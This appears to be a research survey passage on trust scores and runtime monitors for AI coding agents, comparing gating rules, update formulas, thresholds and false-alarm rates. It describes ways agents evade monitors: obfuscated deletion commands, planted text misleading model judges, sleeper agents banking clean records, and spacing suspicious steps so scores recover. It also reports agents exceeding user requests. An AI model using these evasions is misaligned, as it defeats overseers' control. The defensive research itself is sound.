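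Commercial tools make similar choices. PolicyLayer's *MCP tool risk levels* bases severity on whether an action can be reversed, which puts 585,445 read-only tools in the low-risk class. grith's *Operation risk scoring* assigns no risk to an ordinary file read because reads are an agent's most common call and adding risk for them would penalise every session. This is reasonable, and ClawSentry also gives its file-reading tool a 0, but disclosing a password to an outsider is irreversible too. PolicyLayer handles this risk separately by limiting how often an agent can read and which data it can reach.

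He and colleagues tested the nine measures on 108 pairs of short sessions. Both sessions in a pair began with the same steps, and then one drifted towards an attack using only ordinary system tools. They report the area under the curve (AUC), here the probability that a random step from a drifting session scores higher than one from a harmless session. Guessing gives 0.5. Lasting change scored 0.65 to 0.67, and the best result for any measure was 0.73. The test was deliberately hard, because the harmless steps before the drift counted as part of a drifting session.

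That best result came from a measure called Causal Grounding, which checks whether earlier output had revealed the files a command uses. This could help with enumeration, as could comparing the 40 reads with the agent's earlier search results. It would also count against an attempt to open a credentials file that no earlier result mentioned. However, if the agent first lists the folder and finds the credentials file there, the enumeration itself provides the grounding for opening it.

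The Role, Goal and Evidence monitor has a better chance of detecting this drift because it compares the reads with the task. Before the session starts, a language model lists what the task must achieve and what would show that each part is done. At every step, a model fills in a fixed form recording whether the action fits the agent's role, whether it widens the task and which requirement it might complete. Fixed formulas convert these answers into the three departures. If the agent kept reading unrelated files without completing any requirement, its Goal departure could rise even though nothing on the disk had changed. The monitor could add up these small departures over time.

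In a preliminary test on the same pairs, models rated the three axes directly, and their ratings separated drifting from harmless sessions with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99. Comparing this result with that of the nine measures gives the axes an advantage, because the models rated whole sessions while the measures were applied to individual steps. A later check of the full monitor is more convincing. He and colleagues gave harmless sessions a different task but left them otherwise unchanged. The monitor's score rose in nearly every case, so it was evidently responding to how well the actions matched the task.

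We still don't know whether it would catch the 40 reads. The main test set left out code-writing tasks, and its 248 sessions averaged about eight steps each. He et al. also exclude openly malicious actions such as dumping credentials, which they expect other safeguards to stop.

### Fixed rules compared with a model as judge

ClawSentry calculates its score with fixed rules, whereas He and colleagues use a language model to rate or interpret each step. The most obvious difference is speed. Wang and colleagues report in their documentation that ClawSentry's rules take less than 0.3 milliseconds, a short model review less than 3 seconds and a longer investigation less than 30 seconds. For the 47 calls in the example session, the rules would add about 14 milliseconds in total, while a short review of every call could add more than two minutes.

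Model review also takes more compute as a session grows, because the judge has more to read if it rereads the whole record before each call. Yang (2026) notes in *AgentTrust* that a typical Claude Code session can exceed 100,000 tokens, and describes a gate that stores earlier evaluations and examines only the parts of the record that have changed.

Fixed rules always produce the same result for the same input, but attackers can evade them by changing the wording of a command without changing its effect. In Yang's example, a command stores the name of the deletion program in a variable and then runs the variable, so a rule that matches the program's name followed by its options doesn't catch it. AgentTrust rewrites commands in nine ways to expose such tricks before it applies its rules. In one test, it reached the right verdict on about 93% of disguised commands, but this was after Yang had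 patched the rules, so the result may overstate how well it handles new tricks.

According to ClawSentry's documentation, its rules for detecting an agent packing secrets into an archive have to distinguish that from unpacking an archive, listing its contents or printing the word "zip". They also cover more than 20 Python functions that can launch an archiving command. The rules work only when the code spells out the command in full, so they can miss a script that builds it from values calculated at run time. ClawSentry may then send the script to a model.

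A model handles unfamiliar wording better, but its accuracy varies by model. One of the nine measures used by He and colleagues was a model's overall judgement of whether a command was malicious. Its AUC was 0.71 with GPT-4o-mini, 0.70 with Qwen3-4B and 0.61 with Llama-3-8B. The three models scored 0.98, 0.95 and 0.74 on sessions that installed a backdoor, but only 0.67, 0.57 and 0.50 on data theft.

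The breakdown by attack type needs caution, because its values for two other measures are identical across all three models. The models are also small, and stronger ones would probably do better. Still, they agreed much more closely on lasting change, perhaps because that question is about what a command does, not whether it looks suspicious.

Planted text is a bigger problem for a model judge than for fixed rules. A rule that blocks a file will block it whatever the text contains, but a judge has to read material that an attacker may have written, including instructions to approve the next call. Wang and colleagues therefore let their most thorough reviewer inspect files and session records but not run commands, change files or use the network, and the gate makes the final decision. This limits the damage a misled reviewer can do directly, but the reviewer can still miss an attack. Wang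 and colleagues did not test attacks designed to fool their reviewers.

The gates also limit how much a judge model can relax a decision. Yang's AgentTrust keeps the more severe result when the rules and the model disagree, and sends the action for further review if the model is unavailable. In ClawSentry, the model can raise the risk level freely but can lower it only with a separately checked clearance for that action. The software documentation doesn't allow the model to lower it at all. This ban is safer if the model is deceived, but it also means the model can't correct a false alarm from the rules.

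### How many calls reach a model

ClawSentry keeps costs down by sending only some calls to a model. The first tier applies fixed rules to every call. Unclear cases go to a second tier, where a model reviews each case once, using 25 known attack patterns. If a case is still unclear, a third tier can investigate the workspace and session history over several turns.

Wang and colleagues counted the traffic in 300 runs: 60 test cases, each run with five different review models. The first tier handled 8,310 events, the second reviewed 1,036 and the third received 114 requests. They report that model review amounted to 13.8% of first-tier volume, including 1.37% for the third tier.

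Both percentages use the 8,310 first-tier events as the denominator, but the 13.8% adds second-tier and third-tier requests together ((1,036 + 114) / 8,310), so an event that passed through both tiers counts twice. If every third-tier event had already gone through the second tier, models reviewed only 12.5% of events. The third tier received about 11% as many requests as the second.

These shares count reviews and ignore how long each one takes. At the time limits in the documentation, 1,036 short reviews would take up to 52 minutes and 114 long ones up to 57 minutes, so the tier with the fewest reviews could take the most time. The count also leaves out the models that review skill packages before use. Ordinary work might produce a different share, since the test cases contained malicious skills. A diagram in the documentation includes an estimate that about 30% of calls need a closer look.

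Selective review also depends on the rules flagging unclear actions. A model would not normally examine the 40 reads, even though one with knowledge of the task might be better at judging whether they were necessary.

### Actions that no score should permit

Some actions should be forbidden whatever the agent's record. Under ClawSentry's formula, a command to delete every file on a disk would score 1.20 in a trusted session with no bad history. That is high but not critical, and the same score as an attempt to read one credentials file. An operator who never wants an agent to wipe a disk needs a rule that blocks the command whatever its score.

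Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and concluded that a system should authorise each action when the agent attempts it, instead of relying on broad trust granted at the start. The system has to establish whether the right person delegated that particular action, which a valid password does not prove. By the same reasoning, a good trust score should not authorise an action that nobody delegated.

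ClawSentry handles this by applying some rules before it calculates the score. It rates a call as critical if a tool with a danger rating of 3 acts on a target with a sensitivity of at least 2, or if the command itself has a danger rating of 3. The disk deletion meets the second condition, so it is critical despite its score of 1.20. Wang and colleagues describe the score as a way to direct calls to the right review and keep a record, while hard rules can decide a case without it. A later model review cannot erase a hard finding, even if its clearance would otherwise lower the risk.

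Neither hard rule covers the credentials read in the example, because the agent uses a harmless reading tool. The same read through a shell would be critical, so the hard rules restore a difference between tools that the maximum in the formula removes. An operator who wants to block every way of reading the file still needs an explicit rule, like the one in the example session.

Absolute rules can also cover combinations of abilities. Bernstein, a program that starts and manages coding agents, refuses any setup that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted input and a way to communicate externally, according to its *Tool capability matrix and the lethal-trifecta check*. Bernstein's *Lethal-trifecta security model* adds that neither plug-ins nor a mode that bypasses normal permissions can override the refusal. This blocks a common route for data theft without judging the agent's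 behaviour. But a coding agent that reads private code, looks up documentation on the web and publishes its changes may need all three abilities, so the rule can also block useful work.

Even an absolute rule applies only to actions the gate recognises. If a command hides the name of the deletion program in a variable, as in Yang's example, a gate that searches for that name will miss the command, whether the search is used to refuse calls or to score them.

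## Updating the score across a session

A score for one call measures how dangerous that call looks. To follow a whole session, a monitor also needs an update rule, a formula that calculates a new trust score from the old one and the latest outcome. In the example session, the rule determines how heavily three refusals weigh against 44 permitted calls. Published rules differ so much on this that the same 47 calls can leave an agent close to lockdown under one rule and almost fully trusted under another.

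### Large losses and small gains

Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe a gate that issues a short-lived permission for each tool call and keeps a trust score t between 0 and 1 for each agent. After a normal outcome, the new score is

t' = t + r(1 − t),

and after an anomalous outcome it is

t' = t(1 − d).

By default, the score starts at 0.8, with r = 0.01 and d = 0.3. A normal call closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1, and an anomaly cuts the current score by 30%. An outcome counts as anomalous if the gate denies the request or the software hosting the agent labels a completed call anomalous. If the score falls below 0.3, AgentCap revokes all the agent's permissions and puts it in a sandbox.

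The table applies the rule to the example session, assuming that the host labels none of the 40 reads as anomalous.

| Point in the session | Calculation | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.800 |
| After 4 ordinary calls and 40 reads | 1 − 0.2 × 0.99⁴⁴ | 0.871 |
| After the first refusal | 0.871 × 0.7 | 0.610 |
| After the second refusal | 0.610 × 0.7 | 0.427 |
| After the third refusal | 0.427 × 0.7 | 0.299 |

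The agent ends up in the sandbox, but a few more ordinary calls before the refusals would have kept it out, with a score slightly above 0.3. The reads also moved the score in the wrong direction. Each one counted as good behaviour and raised the score, although a long run of reads is a reason to check later calls more closely.

If the host instead labels the reads as anomalous from the twentieth onwards, when ClawSentry's one-minute frequency rule would fire, trust falls to 0.289 at the twenty-second read and the agent is sandboxed before it asks for the credentials. This lockdown is appropriate if the agent is hunting for secrets, but false if it is tracing callers. The formula can't distinguish these cases. Suresh and Gao treat the labels as part of the security configuration, which the operator has to get right.

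This rule usefully limits the credit an agent can build up. An agent at the starting score of 0.8 reaches the sandbox after three anomalies in a row. An agent with a perfect score of 1 falls to 0.343 after three and 0.240 after four, so even the longest clean record delays the sandbox by only one anomaly.

A weakness is that every anomaly lowers the trust score by the same 30%. AgentCap denies requests for many reasons, including a missing preliminary step, and Suresh and Gao count every denial against the agent so that the gate can detect someone probing the policy for gaps. But low trust is itself a reason for denial, so one denial can lead to more denials, which lower the score further.

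In one of Suresh and Gao's sample policies, an agent needs a trust score of at least 0.8 to send money and must have checked the account balance first. Suppose an honest agent at 0.8 tries to pay a bill before checking the balance. The gate denies the payment, and trust falls to 0.56. The agent then checks the balance (assuming this needs less trust) and tries again, but its score, now 0.564, is too low for payments. The second denial lowers the score to 0.395, and a third lowers it to 0.277, which puts the agent in the sandbox after only one real mistake. They tested a range of parameter settings without blocking any legitimate request, but each trial contained only one such request, so the tests were unlikely to reveal this problem.

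### Averaging the whole record

A monitor can instead base trust on the share of an agent's past behaviour that was safe. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for groups of agents that work together, to catch sleeper agents, which behave well until a trigger activates them. Each agent has its own score, which changes based on judgements about the instructions it sends to other agents, rather than decisions about tool calls.

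DynaTrust represents trust with a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about an unknown probability. Here the unknown probability is the chance that the agent's next instruction is safe. The distribution has two parameters, α and β, which work like weighted counts of safe and unsafe outcomes. The trust score is the mean of the distribution:

T = α / (α + β).

A safe outcome adds a weight ω to α, and an unsafe one adds ω × Ψ to β. The weight is at least 1 and is larger for critical tasks such as writing code. The penalty factor Ψ is much larger than 1, so trust grows slowly and falls quickly, as it does in AgentCap. DynaTrust isolates an agent whose score falls below about 0.3.

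Li and colleagues don't give a value for Ψ, so this trace of the example session uses invented settings. α starts at 8 and β at 2, which gives the same initial trust of 0.8 as AgentCap, and ω is 1 and Ψ is 10. After 44 safe outcomes, α is 52 and trust is 52/54, or 0.963. Each of the three refusals then adds 10 to β, and trust falls to 0.813, 0.703 and finally 0.619.

This agent is far from being isolated. Its score would fall below 0.3 only after 12 refusals, compared with two for a new agent with the same settings. Each refusal adds a fixed amount to β, so its effect on the score shrinks as α grows. A single clearly malicious action can make trust collapse, as Li and colleagues argue, but only while the penalty is large compared with the agent's record. A sleeper agent is hard for this rule to catch because it behaves well at first, which builds the record that later protects it.

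In DynaTrust's case study, the running score was slow to identify a compromised agent. The study followed a system for 100 turns, 20 of which were attacks, and the agent mixed these attacks with ordinary work. Its trust score dropped sharply at points such as turns 7 and 34 and recovered a little in between, but DynaTrust did not isolate it until turn 69, when the score reached 0.226. DynaTrust also decides whether to block each instruction, so the attacks before then did not necessarily succeed.

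Trust scores also affect decisions on single instructions. A small model screens every instruction and refers anything unclear or harmful to a jury of other agents. The weight of each juror's vote is its trust score times its stated confidence. For example, if three equally confident jurors have trust scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, the two with the higher scores hold 82% of the vote. This reduces the influence of an agent already under suspicion, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that a coordinated group of malicious agents could support each other.

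The DynaTrust paper also tests the system without its trust updates, using four agent frameworks and five models. In all 20 combinations, the full system blocked more attacks and raised fewer false alarms. On average it blocked about 92% of attacks, compared with 80% without the updates. This is good evidence that keeping a history helped in these tests, but weaker evidence for the Beta formula, because the trust score affects both isolation and the jury's votes.

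The paper's starting values are also unclear. It sets every agent's initial trust to 1.0, but a Beta distribution can't have a mean of 1.0 because β must be greater than 0. The experimental settings list α = 0.95 and β = 0.25, and if those are the starting values, initial trust would be 0.79.

### Steps that shrink as the record grows

SuperLocalMemory makes the protection from a long record an explicit part of its formula. Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, describes a store of long-term memories that several agents share. An agent that writes false memories can mislead the others long after its own session has ended, so the store keeps a trust score for each agent and stops those below 0.3 from writing or deleting. The update rule is

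t' = t + δ / (1 + 0.01n),

where n is the number of signals the store has already recorded for that agent and δ is the size of the latest signal.

| Signal | δ |
|---|---|
| Low error rate | +0.020 |
| Verified recall of a memory | +0.015 |
| Consistent write | +0.010 |
| Write that contradicts other memories | −0.020 |
| Anomalous burst of activity | −0.025 |
| Flagged content | −0.030 |

Agents start with a trust of 1.0. The division makes little difference for a new agent, which would fall below 0.3 after 33 anomalous bursts in a row instead of 29. But after 100 earlier signals, every step is half its original size, and an agent still at full trust would need about 65 bursts to fall that far. After 1,000 earlier signals, it would need about 356. The number of bursts needed is roughly the number of earlier signals plus 100, all divided by three.

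Bhardwaj intends this damping to keep the score stable, and it does prevent a few odd events from undoing months of good work. But it also makes the score least responsive for the oldest agents. AgentCap allows such agents one extra anomaly, while this rule allows them hundreds of extra bursts. The negative steps are only modestly larger than the positive ones, so an agent that mixes good and bad writes can keep its score up fairly easily.

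SuperLocalMemory doesn't control file access, but its formula can be applied to the example session by treating the 44 permitted calls as consistent writes and the three refusals as flagged content. If trust can't rise above 1.0, the agent finishes at 0.938. A system using this rule for tool calls would need much larger steps to react within a session of a few dozen calls.

Bhardwaj reports that trust fell by 72% in a sleeper test, in which an agent performed 100 normal operations and then began to inject false content. Its score ended at 0.249, compared with 0.902 for the benign agents. However, the test used a Beta distribution with a starting trust of 0.667, so it evaluated a rule more like DynaTrust's rather than the damped formula.

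Under the damped formula, an agent at full trust after 100 normal operations would need 84 contradictory writes to fall below 0.3, if each one produced a single signal. By the time the store blocked the agent, it could hold up to 84 false memories. To limit the damage, SuperLocalMemory also records which agent wrote each memory, so that an operator can find the false ones afterwards.

### Risk entries that expire

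None of these three formulas uses a clock. If an agent does nothing for an hour, its trust stays where it was. Li (2026), in *OpenClaw PRISM*, takes the opposite approach in a security layer for the agent OpenClaw. PRISM keeps a risk score made up of entries with a limited lifetime, and it regularly removes those that have expired. In the simplest version of such a rule, each suspicious event i adds pᵢ points at time sᵢ, and the risk at time s is

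R(s) = the sum of pᵢ over all events with s − sᵢ < L,

where L is the lifetime, which operators can set.

This is easy to explain to an operator, who can see from the list which events produced the score and when they will stop counting. Ordinary calls have no effect, so an agent can't lower its risk by doing a lot of harmless work quickly, the way it could raise its trust score under AgentCap. But it can lower its risk by waiting for events to expire, so their lifetime has to suit the pace of the work. A lifetime that covers a whole coding task might cover only a small part of a job that runs for days.

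PRISM adds risk mainly for suspicious text in messages, prompts and tool results. The number of reads in the example session, 40, would not add risk by itself. But if PRISM scanned one of the files and recognised a planted instruction in it, the risk could rise before the agent first tried to access the credentials, which is earlier than a rule based on refusals could react.

A fault in the monitor can also raise the score, so an agent can lose permissions because of an outage it did not cause. If PRISM's scanning service fails to respond, PRISM adds a limited amount of risk instead of blocking the agent. This stops an attacker from escaping all scrutiny by crashing the scanner, but Li found that the extra risk also led PRISM to block some harmless text, such as training examples that quote an attack.

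PRISM keeps separate scores for conversations and sessions. Suspicious messages count towards the conversation score, and suspicious prompts and tool results count towards the session score. If PRISM kept one score for a whole chat channel, an attack on one user's session could restrict another user's agent. The separation works only if OpenClaw labels every event with the correct session. PRISM clears the session score when the session ends, but it can save scores and restore them if the software restarts mid-session.

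No one has measured how much the accumulated risk contributes to PRISM's results. Li says a full evaluation should include a comparison with a version without accumulated risk, but the preliminary tests compare other parts of the system.

### The cumulative-sum test

Factory inspectors faced a similar problem in the first half of the twentieth century. The usual control charts judged each measurement by itself, so they caught large, sudden faults but could miss a machine that had gone slightly out of adjustment and stayed that way. In *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954), the statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative-sum test, usually called CUSUM, which adds up small deviations until they amount to something. Its update rule is

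S' = max(0, S + x − k).

Here S is the running score, which starts at 0, and x measures how suspicious the latest observation is. The allowance k is how much suspicion the test tolerates per observation. It should lie between the average x in normal operation and the average x after a change. S then tends to fall during normal operation and rise after a change, and the test raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h.

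The floor at 0 distinguishes the test from an ordinary running total. Without it, S would fall far below 0 during a long normal period, and a fault would have to raise it back up before the test could react. With the floor, the test treats an agent that has behaved well for 10,000 calls the same as one that has behaved well for ten.

The best choice of x − k is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation after the change divided by its probability before the change. Suppose, for illustration, that a gate refuses 2% of an honest agent's calls and 30% of a drifting agent's. A refusal is then 15 times as likely from a drifting agent, so it adds ln(0.30/0.02) = 2.71 to the score. A permitted call is slightly more likely from an honest agent, so it subtracts 0.34.

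In the example session, the 44 permitted calls keep S at 0. The three refusals raise it to 2.71, 5.42 and 8.12. With a threshold of 6.91, the alarm comes at the third refusal, as in AgentCap. But here the number of ordinary calls before the first refusal does not affect the result, so it no longer depends on the third decimal place.

This test also has proven guarantees that the other rules lack. With logarithmic steps and a threshold of h, an honest agent makes at least eʰ calls on average before a false alarm. The threshold of 6.91 was chosen to make that minimum about 1,000 calls. A drifting agent's score rises by an average of 0.30 × 2.71 − 0.70 × 0.34 = 0.58 per call, so it should reach the threshold after roughly 12 calls. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that no test with the same average time between false alarms can guarantee a shorter expected delay in the worst case, across all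 possible times of the change and everything that could have come before it.

The proof assumes that observations are independent and that we know their probabilities before and after the change. Neither assumption fits an agent very well. Refusals tend to come in clusters, because software may retry a failed call automatically, and three retries would trigger the alarm in the example. The probabilities change when an agent moves from reading code to editing it. A drifting agent also has no fixed refusal rate, particularly if an attacker is adjusting the agent's behaviour to the monitor. The theorem is still useful as a benchmark, because it gives the best trade-off between delay and false alarms under ideal conditions.

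### What forgetting buys and costs

The rules differ most in how they treat old evidence. One way to test this is to reverse the example session, so that the three refusals come before the 44 permitted calls. In the table, the monitor records the score but never imposes a lockdown. The table uses the same invented settings as before for DynaTrust and CUSUM, and the same translation of calls into signals for SuperLocalMemory.

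| Rule | Final score, refusals last | Final score, refusals first |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCap (trust) | 0.299 | 0.534 |
| DynaTrust (trust) | 0.619 | 0.619 |
| SuperLocalMemory (trust) | 0.938 | 1.000 |
| CUSUM (risk) | 8.12 | 0 |

The early refusals have no effect on the final score under CUSUM and keep about two-thirds of their effect under AgentCap. Under PRISM's rule, the result would depend on how much time had passed. DynaTrust gives the same score in either order because it only counts outcomes. It keeps every outcome, good or bad, so enough good ones can make a bad one insignificant.

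In long sessions, the trust score should give less weight to old refusals, because honest agents also make occasional mistakes, such as opening the wrong file or mistyping a path. If a gate refuses 2% of an honest agent's calls, the agent will reach its third refusal after 150 calls on average. A monitor that imposed a lockdown at the third refusal, however long ago the others were, would stop almost every agent that ran for long enough.

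Li and colleagues compared DynaTrust with a version that isolated an agent after a single failed check. The strict version blocked slightly more attacks, 94.8% compared with 92.4%, but it completed only 66.5% of ordinary tasks, while DynaTrust completed 84.9% and the undefended system 85.4%. The strict version also wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless tasks, compared with 2.2% for DynaTrust. Waiting for more evidence can therefore be worthwhile, although DynaTrust tolerates failed checks by averaging rather than by forgetting.

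The drawback is that this recovery can also hide slow drift. If suspicious actions are rare enough, the score recovers between them and never reaches the threshold, whether they are an honest agent's occasional errors or the steps of a theft. In CUSUM, this happens whenever the average suspicion per call stays below k. Li acknowledges the same limit in PRISM, where detecting gradual escalation depends on how long entries last and how an attacker spaces the steps.

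A trust score that discounts past suspicious events more slowly catches more gradual drift but also penalises more honest mistakes. No discount rate avoids this trade-off if the score depends only on the number and timing of suspicious events, because these can be identical in a drifting session and one with honest mistakes. To tell the two apart, a monitor needs other information, such as what the agent was trying to reach.

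### Counts that never decay

One remedy is to keep a second record alongside the forgiving score. It counts a few important events over the whole session and never subtracts anything, so spreading the events out doesn't reduce the total. For example, a gate might track how many different credential files an agent has tried to open, or how much data it has sent outside the company.

Such a count works best for actions that honest work rarely involves. A permanent limit on refused requests for credentials could stay low even in a session that lasts for days, whereas one on file reads would eventually stop any coding agent. In RATION, Du and colleagues use a broader version of the same idea. They add up the total risk over a session and base its limit on what similar tasks have needed in the past.

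AgentCap keeps a narrower count, giving each permission it issues a budget of calls that can only go down. In the sample banking policy, a permission to send money covers one payment and expires after 30 seconds. If an agent passes its permission to another agent, the new budget can't be larger than the old one. But each budget applies to a single permission, so it limits the whole session only if the gate also limits how many permissions the agent can obtain.

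A count limits how much an agent does but doesn't check whether each action is right. In one scenario, Suresh and Gao compared AgentCap with a system that relied only on expiry times and call budgets. That system allowed eight calls before its budget ran out, while AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls by checking what each one was for and where its inputs came from. Permanent counts therefore work better as a backstop for the trust score than as a replacement.

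### Memory of refused effects

The session-history part of ClawSentry's score counts only recent high-risk actions. In the configuration that Wang and colleagues used for their benchmarks, an action stops counting after 300 seconds. ClawSentry also keeps a separate record of refused effects, which lasts for the session and stores what the agent was trying to do rather than points.

After the first refusal in the example session, this record would contain an entry for reading the cloud credentials. ClawSentry checks each new call against the record before choosing the usual level of review, so a second attempt can match the entry even if the score has recovered. An isolated honest error elsewhere would not match it. Unlike a simple count, the record connects two attempts by their aim rather than by how close together they are.

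ClawSentry matches calls by effect and target, so switching from the file-reading tool to a shell doesn't hide a repeated attempt. If a match between calls through different tools is uncertain, ClawSentry sends the new call to its most thorough reviewer before the gate decides.

The memory has two kinds of entry. When the gate makes a final decision against a high-risk action, it stores a detailed fingerprint of the action's effect. When it only postpones a decision, for example to wait for a person's approval, it stores a temporary hold, which prevents the agent from getting around the unanswered request by asking for the same thing in a different form.

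Wang and colleagues tested the memory's contribution by switching it off and leaving the rest of ClawSentry running. On a set of 60 tasks with malicious skills, the attack success rate rose from 12.73% (7 of 55 valid runs) to 19.30% (11 of 57). Four extra attacks are too few to be confident about the size of the effect. The agent also completed slightly more of its own tasks without the memory (29.82% compared with 25.45%), which could be chance or could mean that the memory blocked some legitimate work.

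A mistaken refusal is a particular problem for this kind of memory. If the gate wrongly refuses a configuration file that the task needs, every later attempt to read the file looks like an attempt to get around the refusal. A score that recovers over time would eventually erase the effect of the error, but the memory keeps the error until the session ends or someone corrects it.

The memory also stays empty until the gate refuses or postpones something. It can link the second and third attempts on the credentials to the first, but it holds nothing to link the 40 reads to, since the gate allowed them all. Only the other records, such as a permanent count or a comparison with the task, can catch drift that consists entirely of permitted calls. The memory covers a single session, so it is empty again when the agent starts a new one.

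## Setting thresholds and counting false alarms

A stricter threshold restricts more drifting agents, but it also takes needed permissions from more honest ones. AgentCap, DynaTrust and SuperLocalMemory all act at a trust score of about 0.3, although that number means something quite different in each formula. An operator can set a better threshold by using records of past runs and weighing the harm of restricting an honest agent against the harm of missing a drifting one.

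### Limits taken from past runs

RATION takes its limits from earlier runs of similar tasks. To group similar tasks, Du and colleagues have a language model sort past user requests into a few categories by what the user wanted. In the software part of one benchmark, the categories were quick computation, web retrieval and project maintenance, which includes repairing a failing test. A model then assigns each new request to the category that fits it. Du and colleagues checked these assignments by hand for 100 tasks and found that they matched the requests.

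RATION records three quantities for each past run: tool calls, write or execute calls, and tokens. A write or execute call is one that changes stored data or starts an interaction with an outside party. The 40 reads in the example session would therefore add to the tool calls and tokens but not to the write or execute calls.

Each limit is the 95th percentile of the values from harmless past runs. To find it, RATION sorts the n values from lowest to highest and takes the one in position 0.95n, rounded up. With 100 past repairs, the limit on tool calls is the 95th value. If that limit were 38, RATION would intervene before the 39th call of the example session, which is the 35th read. A limit of 60 would allow all 47 calls.

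About 5% of honest runs should exceed any given limit, but an honest agent has to stay within all three. The share of honest runs that exceed at least one limit could range from 5%, if the same runs exceed all three, to 15%, if no run exceeds more than one. If exceeding one limit were independent of exceeding the others, the share would be 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%. The true share is probably well below that, because a run with many calls usually also uses many tokens.

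These percentages assume many past runs. If a new run comes from the same distribution as n past runs, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. Its chance of exceeding the kth smallest past value is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), or slightly less if some values are tied.

| Past runs | Value used as the limit | Chance that an honest run exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Highest | 25% |
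| 19 | Highest | 5% |
| 20 | Second highest | 9.5% |
| 100 | Sixth highest | 5.9% |

With fewer than 20 past runs, the 95th percentile is always the highest value. With only three, that value may be low enough that a quarter of honest runs exceed it.

### Does the percentile matter?

Du and colleagues repeated their tests on AgentDyn and the telecom part of DTap, with limits at the 80th percentile and at the highest past value.

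| | 80th percentile | 95th percentile | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom: attack success rate | 6.8% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Telecom: task success rate without an attack | 73.6% | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| AgentDyn: attack success rate | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| AgentDyn: task success rate without an attack | 66.7% | 63.3% | 61.7% |

Looser limits did not let more attacks through or interrupt honest work less often in these results, although both would be expected. Agents completed slightly fewer ordinary tasks under the looser limits (61.7%, down from 66.7%), but this is more likely to be chance than a real effect. AgentDyn has only 60 ordinary tasks, so the difference is three tasks.

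The last two AgentDyn columns may reflect the same limit. The benchmark has 20 ordinary tasks in each of three domains, and Du and colleagues set aside a fifth of them for each round of testing. If the agent ran each task once, no category had more than 16 past runs, so the 95th percentile was the highest value. The differences between the columns would then come from ordinary variation between runs.

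The experiment suggests that RATION's results do not depend much on the exact percentile, partly because RATION responds mildly to an exceeded limit, by holding the call and asking the agent to reconsider. A gate that stopped the session would probably be much more sensitive to the percentile. The success rates don't show how many honest runs hit a limit but still finished.

Sorting tasks into categories had a modest effect. When Du and colleagues used one policy for each whole domain instead, the attack success rate rose from 6.4% to 7.5% on telecom and from 1.4% to 2.1% on AgentDyn. Part of the increase may be because merging categories also broadens the list of permitted tools.

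### How many anomalies AgentCap tolerates

AgentCap's threshold does not come from past runs. Since every anomaly cuts the trust score by the same share d, an agent that starts at t₀ has a score of t₀(1 − d)ⁿ after n anomalies in a row. The score falls below the threshold θ when

n = ⌈ln(θ/t₀) / ln(1 − d)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. (If the division gives a whole number exactly, the agent needs one more anomaly to fall below θ.) With the default values of t₀ = 0.8, d = 0.3 and θ = 0.3, the division gives 2.75, which rounds up to 3.

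Suresh and Gao tested 23 configurations, changing one setting at a time. The formula reproduces every result.

| Setting changed | Values tested | Anomalies before the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per anomaly, d (small) | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 10, 5, 3 |
| Loss per anomaly, d (medium) | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 2 each time |
| Loss per anomaly, d (large) | 0.7 | 1 |
| Sandbox threshold, θ | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 4, 3, 2 |
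| Initial trust, t₀ | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 |
| Recovery per normal call, r | 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 | 3 each time |
| Threshold for partial restrictions | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 3 each time |

The recovery rate has no effect here because there are no normal calls between the anomalies. The sweep is therefore a good check that the software follows its rule, but it can't show whether one, three or ten anomalies is the right number to tolerate.

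The trials also cannot be used to estimate false lockdowns in long work, because each contains only one legitimate request. The update rule gives a better idea. After one anomaly at the initial score of 0.8, an agent needs 79 normal calls to get back to 0.8. If the gate refuses an honest agent once in every 25 calls, at regular intervals, the score settles into a range between 0.33 and 0.48, and the agent narrowly avoids the sandbox. At one refusal in every 21 calls, it is eventually sandboxed. Real refusals tend to cluster, so an honest agent could reach the sandbox at a much lower refusal rate.

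### When most alarms are false

The share of sessions that drift also affects how likely an alarm is to be genuine. Suppose a company runs 1,000 sessions and two of them drift. Its monitor catches 95% of drifting sessions and raises a false alarm in 3% of the rest. On average, it produces 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 true alarms and 998 × 0.03 = 29.9 false ones, so only about 6% of alarms are genuine.

Better detection would hardly raise the share of alarms that are genuine, because a monitor that caught every drifting session would produce 2 true alarms instead of 1.9. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 3% to 0.19%.

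Snowflake, a data software company, found a similarly low share of genuine alarms when it reviewed 610 internal sessions that its detector had flagged.

| Reviewers' conclusion | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Even if every unresolved case were dangerous, only 8% of the flagged sessions would be genuine detections. Snowflake cautions that these figures do not represent the detector's accuracy in production, because the detector selected the sessions and the reviewers used a conservative standard. The review includes no estimate of how many dangerous sessions the detector missed. The detector mainly looks for people who misuse agents, although the confirmed cases included agents that did more than the user had asked.

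The false alarms came mostly from work that resembles an attack, such as defensive security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. Snowflake found that neither the technique an agent used nor the model's confidence could replace knowing the context.

Another Snowflake post describes trials of a two-stage detector that uses more context. In about 6,000 sessions from staff who test the company's defences, the detector initially found risky activity by every participant. Once it took into account what they had permission to test, Snowflake issued no alerts. In about 12,000 runs by ordinary engineering staff, the detector flagged three people. One case was genuine, as an agent had terminated a process for all users of a shared cloud workspace. The other two were false alarms caused by software development that looked like network mapping.

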